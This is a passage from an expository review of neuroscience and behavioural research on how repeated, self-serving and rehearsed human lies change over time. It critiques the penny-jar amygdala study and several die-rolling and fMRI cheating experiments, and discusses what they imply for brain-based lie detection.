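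According to Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, activity in this region was high during participants' first lies and then declined. The published analysis doesn't establish this, because a positive d shows only that the relationship between lying and the signal changed over the block, which could happen in several ways. When Garrett and colleagues averaged the response over all trials, they found no positive effect anywhere in the region in either block.

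If the response to a £5 lie starts at 1 unit and fades evenly to 0, its average over the block is 0.5. If it starts at 0.5 and falls evenly to −0.5, the average is 0. Both cases give the same d, but only the first is ordinary habituation, in which a response fades towards nothing. In the second, activity during lies late in the block would be below the comparison level, which habituation alone does not predict. An average near zero is closer to the second case but is not conclusive, because scanner noise could hide a small positive average and the amygdala might be quieter in general while people judge jars.

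The comparison block is also a poor control for lying. Its average dishonesty was −£0.16, so its scores were mostly guessing errors. The comparison shows that the amygdala signal changes over time when people lie for money but not when they guess honestly. However, inflating the numbers is also selfish and harms a partner, so the signal might be adapting to the selfishness or the harm, much as Lee and colleagues' classifier picked up selfishness. A closer control would have let Advisors take money from the Estimator without saying anything false.

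Garrett and colleagues had data that could have tested their theory further. The people in the scanner also did the block in which both players gained, where lies were largest and grew over time. If fading amygdala responses drive escalation, they should appear there too, but the researchers limited the brain analysis to the two blocks in which a single player stood to gain.

### Does a fading response predict the next lie?

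The more ambitious claim is that a fall in the amygdala's response comes before an increase in lying. To test it, the researchers divided the signal on each trial by the dishonesty on that trial:

signal per pound on trial t = signal on trial t ÷ dishonesty on trial t

They then calculated two changes:

fall on trial t = signal per pound on trial t−1 − signal per pound on trial t

increase on trial t+1 = dishonesty on trial t+1 − dishonesty on trial t

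In an invented example, a man lies by £4 on trial 10 and his amygdala signal is 0.8, or 0.2 per pound. On trial 11 he lies by £5 and the signal is 0.5, or 0.1 per pound, so the signal per pound has fallen by 0.1. On trial 12 he lies by £7, an increase of £2. If adaptation weakens restraint, large falls in the signal per pound should tend to come just before large increases in the size of the lie.

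For each person, the researchers fitted a line predicting the increase in dishonesty from the fall in amygdala signal. The slopes were positive on average in the self-serving block (t = 2.48, p = 0.021), but did not differ significantly from zero in the block where lying cost the Advisor money (t = −1.53, p = 0.14). The difference between the two blocks was significant (p = 0.01). Engelmann and Fehr describe this as a "direct link" between the reduced signal and escalation.

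The analysis uses dishonesty on trial t to calculate both the fall in amygdala response and the increase in dishonesty, so the two can be correlated even if the brain plays no part in the increase.

Another invented man, whose lies never escalate, shows why. Each of his lies is £4 or £8 at random, and his amygdala signal is exactly 1 on every trial. His next lie always averages £6, so on average it is £2 smaller after an £8 lie and £2 larger after a £4 lie. His signal per pound is 0.125 for an £8 lie and 0.25 for a £4 lie, which averages 0.1875 over many trials. On average, then, his signal per pound falls by 0.0625 when he tells an £8 lie and rises by 0.0625 when he tells a £4 lie. Falls come before decreases in lying, the opposite of what the researchers found, so when the signal is positive the bias works against their result.

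If his signal is instead −1 on every trial, the region is always a little less active than the comparison level. All the signs for signal per pound flip, so it now rises with an £8 lie and falls with a £4 lie, and falls come before increases in lying. The researchers reported this pattern, but here it comes from a man whose brain does not adapt and whose lies do not grow over time.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether the average signal is above or below zero, and Garrett and colleagues report only that it was not positive. The bias would be small if the average was close to zero, but would favour their hypothesis if it was clearly negative.

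The comparison block does not rule out the bias, because there it runs the other way. Scores in that block are guessing errors on both sides of zero. Suppose a woman's guesses are £2 too high or £2 too low at random, and her signal is always −1. When she is £2 too high, her signal per pound is −0.5, which counts as a fall because her average is 0. Her next score will be £2 lower on average, so falls in signal per pound come before decreases in score. A negative average signal could thus produce a positive slope in the self-serving block and a negative one in the comparison block, as the researchers found. This does not show that bias did produce their result.

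Dividing by dishonesty causes another problem. The baseline for each jar is the average of two guesses, so a score can be as small as 50p. A signal of 0.5 becomes 1 unit per pound for a 50p lie but only 0.1 for a £5 lie. The researchers dropped trials with a score of exactly zero but kept those just above or below it. A few trials on which someone barely lied could therefore strongly influence that person's slope.

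The researchers checked the robustness of the result by repeating the analysis 1,000 times, each time pairing one person's brain data with another person's behaviour. More than 95% of these runs found no significant effect. This rules out explanations that depend only on what all participants had in common. For example, if the correlation arose only because everyone's lies grew while everyone's signal drifted downwards, it would also have appeared in the mismatched pairs.

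Whether shuffling also rules out the bias depends on when the researchers swapped the data. They may have divided one person's raw signal by a second person's dishonesty and used the result to predict the second person's next lie. Dishonesty on trial t would then still appear in both the predictor and the outcome, and a bias strong enough to explain the result should have shown up in many of the shuffled runs. Or they may have calculated the falls from one person's own signal and lies, then used them to predict the other person's increases. The shuffle would then have removed the bias along with any real effect, so it could not show which of the two produced the original result. The researchers describe using one participant's fMRI data to predict another's escalation, which fits either procedure.

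A simpler analysis would avoid the problem by predicting the size of the next lie from the current signal, holding the size of the current lie constant, with no division. Another option is to shuffle each person's signals among their own trials and recalculate everything, which would keep the bias but remove any real link. Both are possible because Garrett and colleagues offer their data on request.

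### How much 25 people can show

The escalation result comes from 55 people and a follow-up. The brain results come from 25 people, and their p values of 0.027 and 0.021 are not far below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The average effects are about half the standard deviation between people. Even if the true effects are that large, an identical experiment with 25 new people would produce a significant result only about 60 to 65% of the time. First reports of an effect also tend to overstate it, because studies that find a large effect are more likely to reach significance and get published. If the true effect were half as large as reported, a study would need about 140 people to have an 80% chance of finding it.

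Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist at the University of Reading who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the idea was intriguing but that researchers needed to replicate the result in a larger sample, partly to examine the many other brain regions that generate and regulate emotion.

The field as a whole also warrants caution. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, analysed 286 results from 99 articles on dishonesty and estimated that only about 38% of the significant results would be significant again in an exact replication. The articles came from a collection built around four common tasks, such as reporting private die rolls, but not the penny jar task. Bartoš also says that his estimate does not apply to any particular article. He suggests that results with large samples and p values below 0.001 are more likely to replicate. The growth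 of self-serving lies in the follow-up meets the p value threshold, but neither of the main brain results does.

### Other regions

The researchers then repeated the main analysis in three other brain regions that might matter for lying. With 25 people, a t value must be above about 2.06 to be significant.

| Region, in the self-serving block | Lies weighted by trial position | Fall in signal predicting the next increase |
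|---|---|---|
| Emotion region, mostly amygdala | 2.36 | 2.48 |
| Anterior insula | 1.42 | 2.11 |
| Nucleus accumbens | 1.37 | 0.11 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.73 | 1.25 |

The nucleus accumbens, which responds strongly to rewards, did not adapt significantly, and neither did the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The anterior insula, which is linked to unpleasant feelings, showed some adaptation.

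The nucleus accumbens and the anterior insula have nearly the same value in the first column, and both values are in the same direction as the amygdala's. The difference between 2.36 and 1.37 may be due to chance, and the researchers do not report a test of whether the amygdala adapted more than the other regions did.

The prefrontal result is probably the most interesting one for lie detection. According to the effort account, a control region should keep responding as long as a person has to hold back the truth, so a detector based on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex might still work after someone has lied 60 times. In the table, the region's response to dishonesty did not change detectably over the block, but this would also be true if it never responded to dishonesty at all. Advisors also had to guess the amount in a new jar and invent a false number each time, so they had practice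 at lying but not at any particular lie.

Any adaptation in the anterior insula, another region that recurs in lie-minus-truth scans, would be a more serious problem for a detector that relied on it. The polygraph is more vulnerable, since it measures bodily arousal directly. Garrett writes that adaptation may have implications for polygraph and fMRI lie detection in court, among other things.

### What exactly faded

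The researchers think that the fading signal reflects a weakening emotional response, but they did not measure emotion. They did not record heart rate or sweating while people lied, or ask them how they felt after each trial. Sharot told Goode that the amygdala activity was certainly related to lying, but that calling it a negative emotional reaction was "only speculation".

Inferring an emotion from amygdala activity is another reverse inference. The Neurosynth map makes it somewhat more defensible, because it estimates how likely a study is to involve emotion given activation in a particular place, which is the direction of the inference. But the estimate is based on the words used in thousands of articles about other tasks, and the probability may be quite different for someone guessing the contents of a penny jar. The amygdala also responds to pleasant things, so its declining response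 could reflect fading pleasure. Garrett and colleagues think this is less likely, since the nucleus accumbens, the region most closely tied to pleasure, did not show the same pattern. That argument is not very strong, with a t value of 1.37 from 25 people.

Engelmann and Fehr agree that the results fit a blunted emotional response, such as a fading sense of guilt, but want better evidence. They suggest measuring bodily arousal as people adapt to lying, since it should decline along with the amygdala signal, and asking people what they feel and whether they notice their standards slipping. They also doubt that the amygdala works alone. They favour the view that emotions arise from networks that include prefrontal regions involved in judging honesty, and suggest that the amygdala's input to such a network may gradually weaken. They add that some people may slide into habitual dishonesty more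 easily because their amygdala reacts less to begin with.

Amitai Shenhav, a psychologist at Brown University, suggested to Goode that participants might have concluded, since nobody punished them, that lying was not so bad in this setting. On this account, the amygdala signal changes because their view of the situation changes. Someone who learns over 60 trials that lies go unpunished in a laboratory has learned nothing about how a detective will respond to them, and the fear could return in full at the police station. Guilt that had worn away through years of fraud might not return so easily. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because it never gave participants feedback or threatened them with punishment. Shenhav urged caution about extending the findings to everyday dishonesty, where people risk a reprimand or damage to their reputation.

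### Lies for someone else's benefit

The follow-up offers weak evidence about endorsed deception. When a lie helped only the Estimator, people overstated the amount by significantly more than zero from the start of the block. When it helped only themselves, their dishonesty was not distinguishable from zero at the start, and it grew from there. This is roughly what one would expect if people have to get used to lying for themselves but not to lying for others, though the two starting levels did not differ significantly from each other.

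Garrett and colleagues suggest that people may regard lying only to benefit someone else as morally acceptable. If so, a detector that relied on unease would miss these lies from the first trial, but would miss selfish lies only after repetition. However, the researchers did not scan anyone telling such selfless lies. In the only scanned block where lying would have helped only the Estimator, it would also have cost the Advisor money, and on average participants told the truth.

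## Other studies of people who lie repeatedly by choice

The penny-jar experiment supports the claims that self-serving lies grow with repetition and that a fading response in the amygdala allows them to grow. When researchers tested the first claim with other tasks, lies became more common in some experiments and stayed level or became rarer in others. These differences seem to be partly due to how the experimenters paid people.

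### Do lies usually grow?

*How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments with different outcomes. Welsh and colleagues (2015) gave people three rounds of matrix puzzles with more money at stake each time, and the lying rate rose from round to round. Effron and colleagues gave people 20 rounds of a deception task and paid them the total from all rounds. Participants lied less while they knew many rounds remained, and more when they realised they had one last chance.

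Serious dishonesty may not usually develop through small steps. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis and colleagues, 2017) found that people were more likely to commit serious corruption when the opportunity came abruptly than when they had worked up to it through minor corruption. Someone who goes straight to a big lie has told no smaller ones that could have weakened their emotional response, so on the emotion account that lie should still be fairly easy to detect.

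*Cognitive load promotes honesty* (Reis, Pfister and Foerster, 2022) reports three experiments with enough trials to show a trend. In the first, 40 people each rolled a die under a cup 90 times and typed in the result while remembering a string of letters. Only they could see the die. Each point was supposedly worth one cent if they then recalled a letter correctly. Honest reports should average 3.5, so a higher group average is a sign of lying.

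The average report fell from 3.82 in the first half to 3.70 in the second. This reduced the excess over 3.5 by more than a third, though the decline narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). The result does not support escalation, but it also does not prove that lying declines.

The die task leaves less room for escalation than the penny jar did. A participant who reports a six every time from the start cannot exaggerate any further, whereas Advisors could always add another pound. The die task also has no partner who loses money, and the letters may have tired people or distracted them from lying. Reis and colleagues thought the payment rule was the most likely explanation.

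### How payment could reverse the trend

Garrett and colleagues told participants that one randomly chosen trial would decide their pay, while Reis and colleagues told theirs that every trial would count. To see why this could matter, suppose that the temptation to lie is the pull of the money minus the discomfort of lying. If the pull starts at 10 and the discomfort at 8, the temptation starts at 2. After 50 trials, the discomfort has faded to 5.

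If one random trial decides the pay, the participant has not earned anything yet and the pull is still 10. The difference between the pull and the discomfort has grown to 5, so people lie more. If every trial pays, someone who has already collected a few euros may care less about the next few cents. If the pull has dropped to 6, the difference is 1, and people lie less than they did at the start, even though their discomfort has faded just as much. These invented numbers show that lying can decline even when people habituate, so behaviour alone cannot settle whether the discomfort fades.

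Reis and colleagues tested the idea in their second experiment by having 46 people roll dice at home, in two blocks of 45 rolls under each payment rule. They expected lying to fall when every trial counted toward payment and to stay level when only one did. Neither the payment rule nor the passage of time made a significant difference. If anything, reports rose slightly from the first block to the second under both rules, though they fell within three of the four blocks. The researchers suggest that the message announcing the bonus after each block briefly renewed people's interest in the money.

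They also found no significant change over time in their third experiment, which had 66 people. However, they chose their sample sizes to detect the effect of memorising letters, so they could have missed a modest trend in lying.

Wu and colleagues found the effect of payment that Reis and colleagues had looked for. They recruited 76 students who said they had come for the money. Each student rolled a die on a screen as often as they liked in each of 20 rounds and was asked to write down the first result by hand. The researchers told the students that, because of a programming fault, the computer kept only the last roll. It actually stored the first roll too, so the researchers could identify individual lies, which is impossible with a die under a cup. The lying rate rose over the rounds among students who expected pay for one random round. Among those who expected pay for all the rounds,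 it rose and then fell.

Their method exaggerates this contrast. They fitted the total-pay group with a curve of the form

lying rate = a × round² + b × round

which must pass through zero at round 0. A curve of this kind can show a rise and fall that never happened. If a group lied on exactly 20% of rolls in every round, the best-fitting curve would start near 4%, peak at 24% around round 12 and drop to about 15% by round 20. A separate test that did not use the curve still found that the two groups changed differently over the rounds (p < 0.001), so payment probably did matter, but the shape of the decline is doubtful.

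Wu and colleagues then paid everyone their total winnings and varied how satisfied people were with their pay. In a study of 130 students, half received a basic fee of 8 yuan on top of their winnings. Those without the fee lied 3.4 times on average in 20 rounds, and their lying rate rose by about 0.6 percentage points a round. Those with the fee lied 1.5 times on average, and their rate fell by 0.2 points a round, a change within two standard errors of zero. In another study, of 128 students, the researchers set the basic fee at 10% or 60% of what each person had named as ideal pay, and the trends again went in opposite directions.

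The students without a basic fee in the second study do not fit their explanation. They had almost the same deal as the total-pay group in the first study, yet their lying rose steadily. The main difference was that they had to add up their earnings every five rounds and rate how satisfied they were. Accumulating pay is therefore not enough to stop lying from escalating.

Paying participants for one randomly chosen trial isolates habituation, but it is unlike most real dishonesty. An employee who pads her expenses keeps the money every month, and whether her claims grow may depend on how underpaid she feels as well as how guilty.

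### Whether the feeling fades

These die-rolling experiments did not record brain activity or bodily arousal, so they test escalation but not the explanation that Garrett and colleagues gave for it. Reis and colleagues called the evidence on escalation scarce. They proposed measuring skin conductance during the die task to see whether the unpleasant response to lying declines. They write that if it doesn't, the theoretical basis for escalation would be weaker.

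Such an experiment would be cheap compared with a scan, and could easily include several hundred people. It should also measure the response when people honestly report a six, to control for boredom.

### Cheating on coin tosses

Scans of people who cheat by choice raise another problem for lie detection, because the brain activity that accompanies a lie may depend on who is lying. In *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, Greene and Paxton (2009) scanned 35 people as they predicted computerised coin tosses, winning money for correct predictions and losing it for wrong ones. On some trials, participants recorded their predictions in advance, but on others they predicted privately and afterwards reported whether they had been right, which let them cheat. To explain why some predictions were private, the researchers told participants that the study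 was about paranormal ability and that people might predict the future better in private.

Greene and Paxton classed 14 people as dishonest because they claimed to be right 84% of the time on average. The researchers classed the 14 with the lowest scores, who averaged 52%, as honest and the other seven as ambiguous.

The researchers wanted to know whether honest people resist temptation (the "Will" hypothesis) or don't feel it (the "Grace" hypothesis). They compared losses that a person could have avoided by lying with losses that the person could do nothing about. If honesty takes willpower, the avoidable losses should produce more activity in the prefrontal regions that help with self-control, and people should take longer to report them.

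The honest group was no slower to report avoidable losses (556 milliseconds on average) than unavoidable ones (580). Their scans showed no significant difference between the two, even when the researchers relaxed the threshold and looked only at the regions where the cheaters' scans had differed. All 14 said afterwards that they had known they could cheat.

Cheaters took 800 milliseconds to admit a loss they could have avoided by cheating, compared with 611 milliseconds for an unavoidable loss. Control regions on both sides of the brain were also more active when they admitted the avoidable losses. When they claimed wins on trials where they could cheat, the extra activity was limited to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, so the control regions responded most strongly when cheaters told the truth.

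Part of this difference may come from the design. Guesses about coin tosses are right half the time, so someone who claims 84% accuracy is lying on about 34 tosses in 100, and only about 40% of the claimed wins are lies. Most of the "dishonest" wins scanned were therefore honest, which would dilute any response to lying. Admitted losses are almost all honest, so that comparison is cleaner. The data cannot show how strongly the control regions respond to an individual lie.

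They do show that those regions can respond strongly even when a person isn't lying. According to Medical Xpress' *Neuroimaging suggests that truthfulness requires no act of will for honest people* (2009), a brain-based lie detector would have to distinguish lying from the temptation to lie.

### Habitual cheaters and mostly honest people

Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020), in *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters but cheating in those who are honest*, used a task that identifies individual lies. They told 40 people in a scanner that every pair of pictures they would see had three differences, and offered 5, 20 or 40 cents for finding all three. Participants saw each pair for six seconds, then answered yes or no to whether they had found all three, without having to point them out. Only half of the pairs had three differences. The others had one or two, so a yes to any of those was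 false.

People cheated on 26% of these opportunities on average, but the median was 14%. A few people cheated almost every time. Neither the size of the reward nor the trial number made a difference, so cheating did not escalate here.

Some of the false answers may have been mistakes. People said yes on 36% of the pairs with two differences and 16% of the pairs with one. Speer and colleagues think that people cheat more readily when the lie is smaller. But someone who has found two differences and believes there is a third could also more easily convince herself that she saw it.

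Of the regions the researchers examined, the most useful for predicting a choice was the left inferior frontal gyrus, which helps people hold back a response. It also recurs in lie-minus-truth scans. Its effect depended on the person. In their model, one more unit of activity changes the log odds of cheating by

effect = 0.42 − 0.38 × c

where c measures how much the person cheats compared with the average, apparently in standard deviations. For someone who cheats at the average rate, c is 0, and extra activity multiplies the odds of cheating by about 1.5. For someone two standard deviations above, who cheats on roughly 78% of opportunities, it multiplies them by about 0.7. Extra activity makes a lie more likely in the first person and less likely in the second.

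The researchers conclude that control regions help people act against their usual inclination, whether that is to cheat or to be honest. The evidence is weaker for habitual cheaters than for everyone else. In the formula, the effect changes direction at c = 1.1, a cheating rate of around 55%, and only a minority of the 40 participants can have cheated that much. The supporting whole-brain comparison, in which frequent cheaters showed more activity when they chose honesty, did not correct its threshold for the number of voxels.

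Speer and colleagues also trained a model on 70% of the data, using activity in two control regions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.76 on the remaining 30%. This is much higher than the 0.566 that Lee and colleagues got on single lies, but the two figures may not be comparable. Speer's model included a separate baseline for each person, and if the test trials came from people in the training data, those baselines could account for much of the model's performance. For example, if one person cheats on 90% of opportunities and another on 10%, a rule that labels every choice by the first as cheating and every choice by the second as honest has an AUROC of 0.9 without using a scan.

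Abe's (2020) commentary, *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, points out that activity in the inferior frontal gyrus does not distinguish an honest person who decides to cheat from a cheater who decides to be honest. It suggests looking for finer patterns within the region. A follow-up paper, *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*, concludes that the two decisions involve different neural mechanisms. If this finding holds up, a detector could in principle learn to separate them, but it would need many examples of both.

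Without such a pattern, an examiner can't interpret strong control activity unless they know whether the suspect usually lies, which they seldom do. The activity suggests a lie if the suspect is mostly honest, but a truthful answer if the suspect is a habitual liar. Repeated lying could also turn an honest person into a habitual liar, which would change what the signal means for that person. This is a guess, because Speer and colleagues compared different people rather than following the same people over time.

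### Is lying still hard for people who do it often?

Response times are consistent with this. Shuster and Levy (2020), in *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty*, scanned 28 people who could send a partner either a true message or a false one that paid the sender more. On average, lies took 2.88 seconds and truths 2.86, which suggests that lying was no harder than telling the truth. But people who lied often took longer to tell the truth than to lie, and people who seldom lied took longer to lie (a correlation of −0.8). A detector that treats slow responses as a sign of lying would therefore tend to mistake frequent liars' truths for lies and their lies for truths.

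They also found that the right amygdala was less active when the sender stood to gain more from a lie, though amygdala activity was not a marker of lying in their results. This effect reflects the money on offer rather than repeated lying, so it doesn't test habituation, but it is another reason why lower amygdala activity need not mean that guilt has worn off.

Experiments by Reis and colleagues suggest that lying still takes effort for frequent liars. In the first two, people lied less when they had more letters to remember, as expected if lying uses mental capacity. When the researchers removed the people who lied most, the effect was no longer significant in any experiment. They infer that frequent liars may drive the effect, and that these people do not simply produce prepared lies with ease. However, they acknowledge that removing participants also makes any effect harder to detect.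 In the third experiment, the letters had no overall effect on lying.

Honesty can take effort even for honest people. In *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked people which side of a square contained more red dots, in a task that tempted them to give a profitable answer. When the right answer was ambiguous, honest people took longer to respond than dishonest ones. A suspect trying to be accurate about an uncertain memory may also be slow to answer.

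In *Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making modulates anterior insular and cingulate cortex*, Dupont, Santangelo and colleagues (2023) had participants play a card game in which they could lie to an opponent about who had won, sometimes with a risk that the opponent would find out. People lied less for their own gain under this risk, and when they did lie, part of the left anterior insula was more active than when they lied in private. This is relevant to Shenhav's suggestion that the penny-jar participants had learned that their lies would go unpunished, but Dupont and colleagues did not test whether the response changed over repeated lies.

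They also gave participants a questionnaire about how willing they were to manipulate others. The more manipulative participants had less activity in the left anterior cingulate cortex, a region that responds to conflict between possible actions, when they told risky lies for their own gain, and more when they told a truth that cost them money. These correlations come from 15 people, and the published coefficients have the opposite signs to those described in the text, presumably by mistake. If the text is right, lies are hardest to detect in this region when the people telling them feel the least conflict about it.

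## Rehearsed lies and lies the speaker approves of

A suspect may have weeks to prepare before questioning, whereas volunteers in a typical lie-minus-truth scan start lying minutes after they hear the instructions. Practice makes lying faster, at least under some conditions. It is much less certain whether practice also makes lies harder to detect in a scan, and there is even less evidence about lies the speaker approves of.

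### Why practice should weaken an effort signal

If prefrontal regions work harder during a lie because the liar has to override the truth, the amount of work should depend on how strongly each answer comes to mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

effort = strength of the true answer − strength of the false answer

A burglar's true answer to "Where were you on Tuesday night?" has a strength of 10, and "at my brother's" has a strength of 4, so the lie takes 6 units of effort. After fifty rehearsals, the false answer has a strength of 9 and the lie takes 1 unit. The lie-minus-truth contrast in those regions should shrink, although he is no less dishonest than before. If a detective then asks what his brother cooked, and the burglar hasn't thought about it, the effort goes back up to about 6 units.

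A fading emotional response should work differently from rehearsal. Whatever faded in the penny-jar experiment was not a reaction to one particular lie, since the numbers kept changing. If the same thing happened to the burglar, he would also be calmer about lies he had never told before, and an unexpected question would not help the detective. But his calm might not last at the police station, where a well-learned answer should still come to mind quickly.

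### Training people to lie faster

In *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth*, Hu, Chen and Fu (2012) trained people to lie about who they were. Their 48 participants, in Jinhua, China, saw their own name, birth date and hometown mixed with a stranger's. In the honest block, they pressed one key for their own details and another for the stranger's. In the deceptive block, they pretended to be the stranger and did the reverse. People could have done this just by swapping the keys, so the researchers also showed the words "SELF" and "OTHER", whose correct keys stayed the same in both blocks.

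Over the whole experiment, lies took 596 milliseconds on average and truthful answers 521. After a first round, the researchers split the participants into three groups of 16. One group spent 15 minutes on an unrelated task. A second group saw its own results, learned that slow and inaccurate answers gave its lies away, and was told to speed up. The third group, the training group, got the same instructions and completed three more deceptive blocks, 360 trials in all. Everyone then repeated the original test.

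The unrelated task did not change the gap between lies and truths. Instruction alone cut the gap from 112 milliseconds to 63, and instruction with training cut it from 109 to 16. The 16-millisecond gap was not significantly different from zero, and Hu and colleagues concluded that training had eliminated the difference. With 16 people, however, the result is compatible with a gap of anywhere from zero to about 40 milliseconds. Lies were also slightly less accurate than truths (93% against 96%), and training did not change this.

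It is also unclear how much the 360 training trials added to the instruction. The gap shrank by 93 milliseconds with training and by 49 without it, but the difference of 44 milliseconds has a standard error of about 26 and is not significant. Comparing only the final gaps favours training more clearly (by 47 milliseconds, with a standard error of about 18). The researchers do not report a direct test of either difference. Training probably helps, but people seem to get about half the benefit just from learning what gives them away.

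Hu and colleagues suggest that instruction alone may be enough for people to lie fluently about something recent, such as the details of a mock crime committed ten minutes earlier. Lying about their own name is harder because they have answered to it all their lives. If so, a real suspect might need less training than these volunteers did to lie fluently about something that happened last week.

### Does practice carry over to other questions?

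In the burglar example, practice helps only with the rehearsed answer. In *Learning to Lie* (2012), Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues tested this with 42 students at Ghent University. They asked the students yes-or-no questions about what they had done that day, such as whether they had drunk water, and the students lied or told the truth depending on the colour of the answer labels.

The researchers divided the questions into two sets. On the comparison questions, everyone lied half the time throughout the experiment. On the practice questions, everyone lied half the time before and after training, but during training the frequent-lie group always lied, the frequent-truth group never did, and the control group still lied half the time. The frequent-lie group therefore lied on 75% of all questions during training, and the frequent-truth group on 25%. The table shows how much longer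 lies took than truths, in milliseconds. It has no figures for the practice questions during training because two of the groups gave only one kind of answer.

| Questions | Group | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Frequent lies | 222 | 53 | 180 |
| Comparison | Control | 148 | 145 | 171 |
| Comparison | Frequent truths | 163 | 239 | 127 |
| Practice | Frequent lies | 111 | – | 24 |
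| Practice | Control | 226 | – | 131 |
| Practice | Frequent truths | 189 | – | 269 |

While the frequent-lie group was lying most of the time, it also lied more quickly on the comparison questions. This advantage mostly disappeared once the group returned to lying half the time, and the three groups no longer differed significantly. So a period of frequent lying did not make people better at lying in general. Van Bockstaele and colleagues offer several explanations for the temporary effect. People are quicker to repeat what they have just done, so a lie is faster after another lie than after a truth. They are also slower to give a rare kind of answer, or they may keep the more common task foremost in mind.

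The researchers conclude that training had a lasting effect on answers to the practice questions. After training, the gap between lying and telling the truth was smallest in the frequent-lie group and largest in the frequent-truth group, and this trend was significant (p < 0.005). But the frequent-lie group already had the smallest gap on these questions before training. Its gap then fell by 87 milliseconds, while the control group's fell by 95. The groups' changes did not differ significantly in response times (p = 0.11), but they did in errors (p < 0.05), partly because the frequent-truth group got worse at lying while the other two groups got better.

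Each group had only 14 people, and the gaps varied by about 200 milliseconds from person to person, so changes of this size could easily be noise. The experiment is better evidence that practice fails to carry over to other questions than that it makes the practised lies easier. Hu and colleagues have stronger results for the practised lies, but they did not test untrained questions.

Two older experiments found less benefit from practice. In one, by Johnson, Barnhardt and Zhu (2005), as described by Van Bockstaele and colleagues, people memorised a list of words and then lied or told the truth about which words they recognised. Practice did not change how much harder lying was than telling the truth, as measured by behaviour or by the brain's electrical responses. In the other, by Vendemia, Buzan and Green (2005), people lied half the time over three sessions. The difference in errors between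 lies and truths shrank, but the difference in speed did not.

These experiments may not have been fair tests of practice. Johnson's participants alternated between honest and deceptive blocks, which may have undone whatever they learned, and Vendemia's told as many truths as lies. Hu and colleagues add that people who repeat a task without trying to get faster may not improve much. A suspect preparing for an interview is trying to improve, so he is more like the people Hu trained than those in the older studies.

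Whether practice can make lying easier is not settled. *When deception becomes easy* concludes that the more recent evidence suggests it can. *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* calls the question a "heated debate" and notes that no study had reported a reversal, in which lies became faster than truths. If practice can close the gap in response times but not reverse it, a test based on those times would miss well-rehearsed liars but would not mistake their truthful answers for lies. The frequent liars in Shuster and Levy's experiment were slower when they told the truth, but this may be because they chose when to lie.

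Van Bockstaele and colleagues suggest asking a suspect many questions with answers that the police can check, so that he has to keep telling the truth. In the frequent-truth group, this increased the extra time that lying took on the comparison questions from 163 to 239 milliseconds. But if some of that increase comes from the lies being rare, a scan might detect the rarity instead of the lie, and an innocent suspect who gives one unusual answer after thirty routine ones could look like a liar.

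### Scans of rehearsed lies

Response times are only indirect evidence about the brain. A faster lie suggests that the person is doing less mental work, but the work may just have moved to another brain region. *Neural correlates of different types of deception* (2003) reports the most directly relevant experiment. Ganis, Kosslyn and colleagues scanned people as they told different kinds of lie, classified by whether the person had memorised them beforehand and whether they fitted into a coherent story.

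Spontaneous lies that did not belong to a story produced more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex than well-rehearsed lies that did. This fits the effort account, since a memorised answer should compete more equally with the truth and so cause less conflict. But the well-rehearsed lies produced more activity in the right anterior frontal cortex, so practice did not simply reduce activity everywhere.

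A detector that relied mainly on the anterior cingulate would therefore tend to miss rehearsed lies. Researchers could train it on rehearsed lies as well, so that it also used the right anterior frontal region. But an honest person who has given the police the same true account six times is also retrieving a well-learned story, and memory retrieval alone activates several of the regions that appear in lie-minus-truth scans. A useful study would compare rehearsed lies with equally rehearsed truths.

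The rehearsed lies also formed a coherent story and the spontaneous ones did not, so either the rehearsal or the coherence could explain the pattern. It would be cleaner to scan the same people telling the same lie before and after rehearsing it, and to compare that lie with a truthful answer they rehearsed equally often.

Some evidence from brain stimulation suggests that the prefrontal cortex still contributes to memorised lies. *Modulation of Untruthful Responses with Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* compared passing a weak electric current through the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides of the head with a sham procedure. People who received the real current told memorised lies about their own past at a speed closer to that of their truthful answers than people in the sham group did. If the region played no part in telling memorised lies, stimulating it should have made no difference.

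The current worked in either direction. One group had the positive electrode on the left and the negative on the right, another had the reverse, and both differed from the sham group by about the same margin (p = 0.035 and p = 0.044). This is odd because the positive electrode is usually thought to make the cortex beneath it more excitable and the negative one less, so opposite arrangements would more naturally have opposite effects. Perhaps either side of the brain can produce the effect, or perhaps the current helped in some less specific way, such as by making people more alert. The earlier experiment, which disturbed the same region with magnetic pulses, found no detectable effect on lying, though its lies were about playing cards.

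### Psychopathic traits and antisocial personality disorder

Some people may need less practice than others. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulativeness and a lack of guilt or empathy. It affects about 1% of the general population but about 20% of prisoners, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* (Johanson, Vaurio and colleagues, 2020). Lie detection in criminal cases would therefore involve people with psychopathy much more often than laboratory studies that recruit students.

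Shao and Lee (2017) trained 52 students in lying, 29 of whom had scored high on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, as reported in IFLScience's *Study Confirms That Psychopaths Are Better At Learning To Lie, Surprising Nobody* (2017). The high scorers were not diagnosed psychopaths, despite the headline. They became faster at lying, while the low scorers' response times did not change, according to IBTimes UK. Tatia Lee told reporters that the processes needed to suppress the truth, including attention and working memory, were reduced in the high scorers. Johanson and colleagues list the study as finding lower activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex during lies.

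This conflicts with the result of Hu and colleagues, whose training worked on volunteers they had not selected for any trait. Shao and Lee's low scorers may have received less training or a harder task. If only some people benefit from training, a detector could still work on most people who have been trained but fail on those the police most want to identify.

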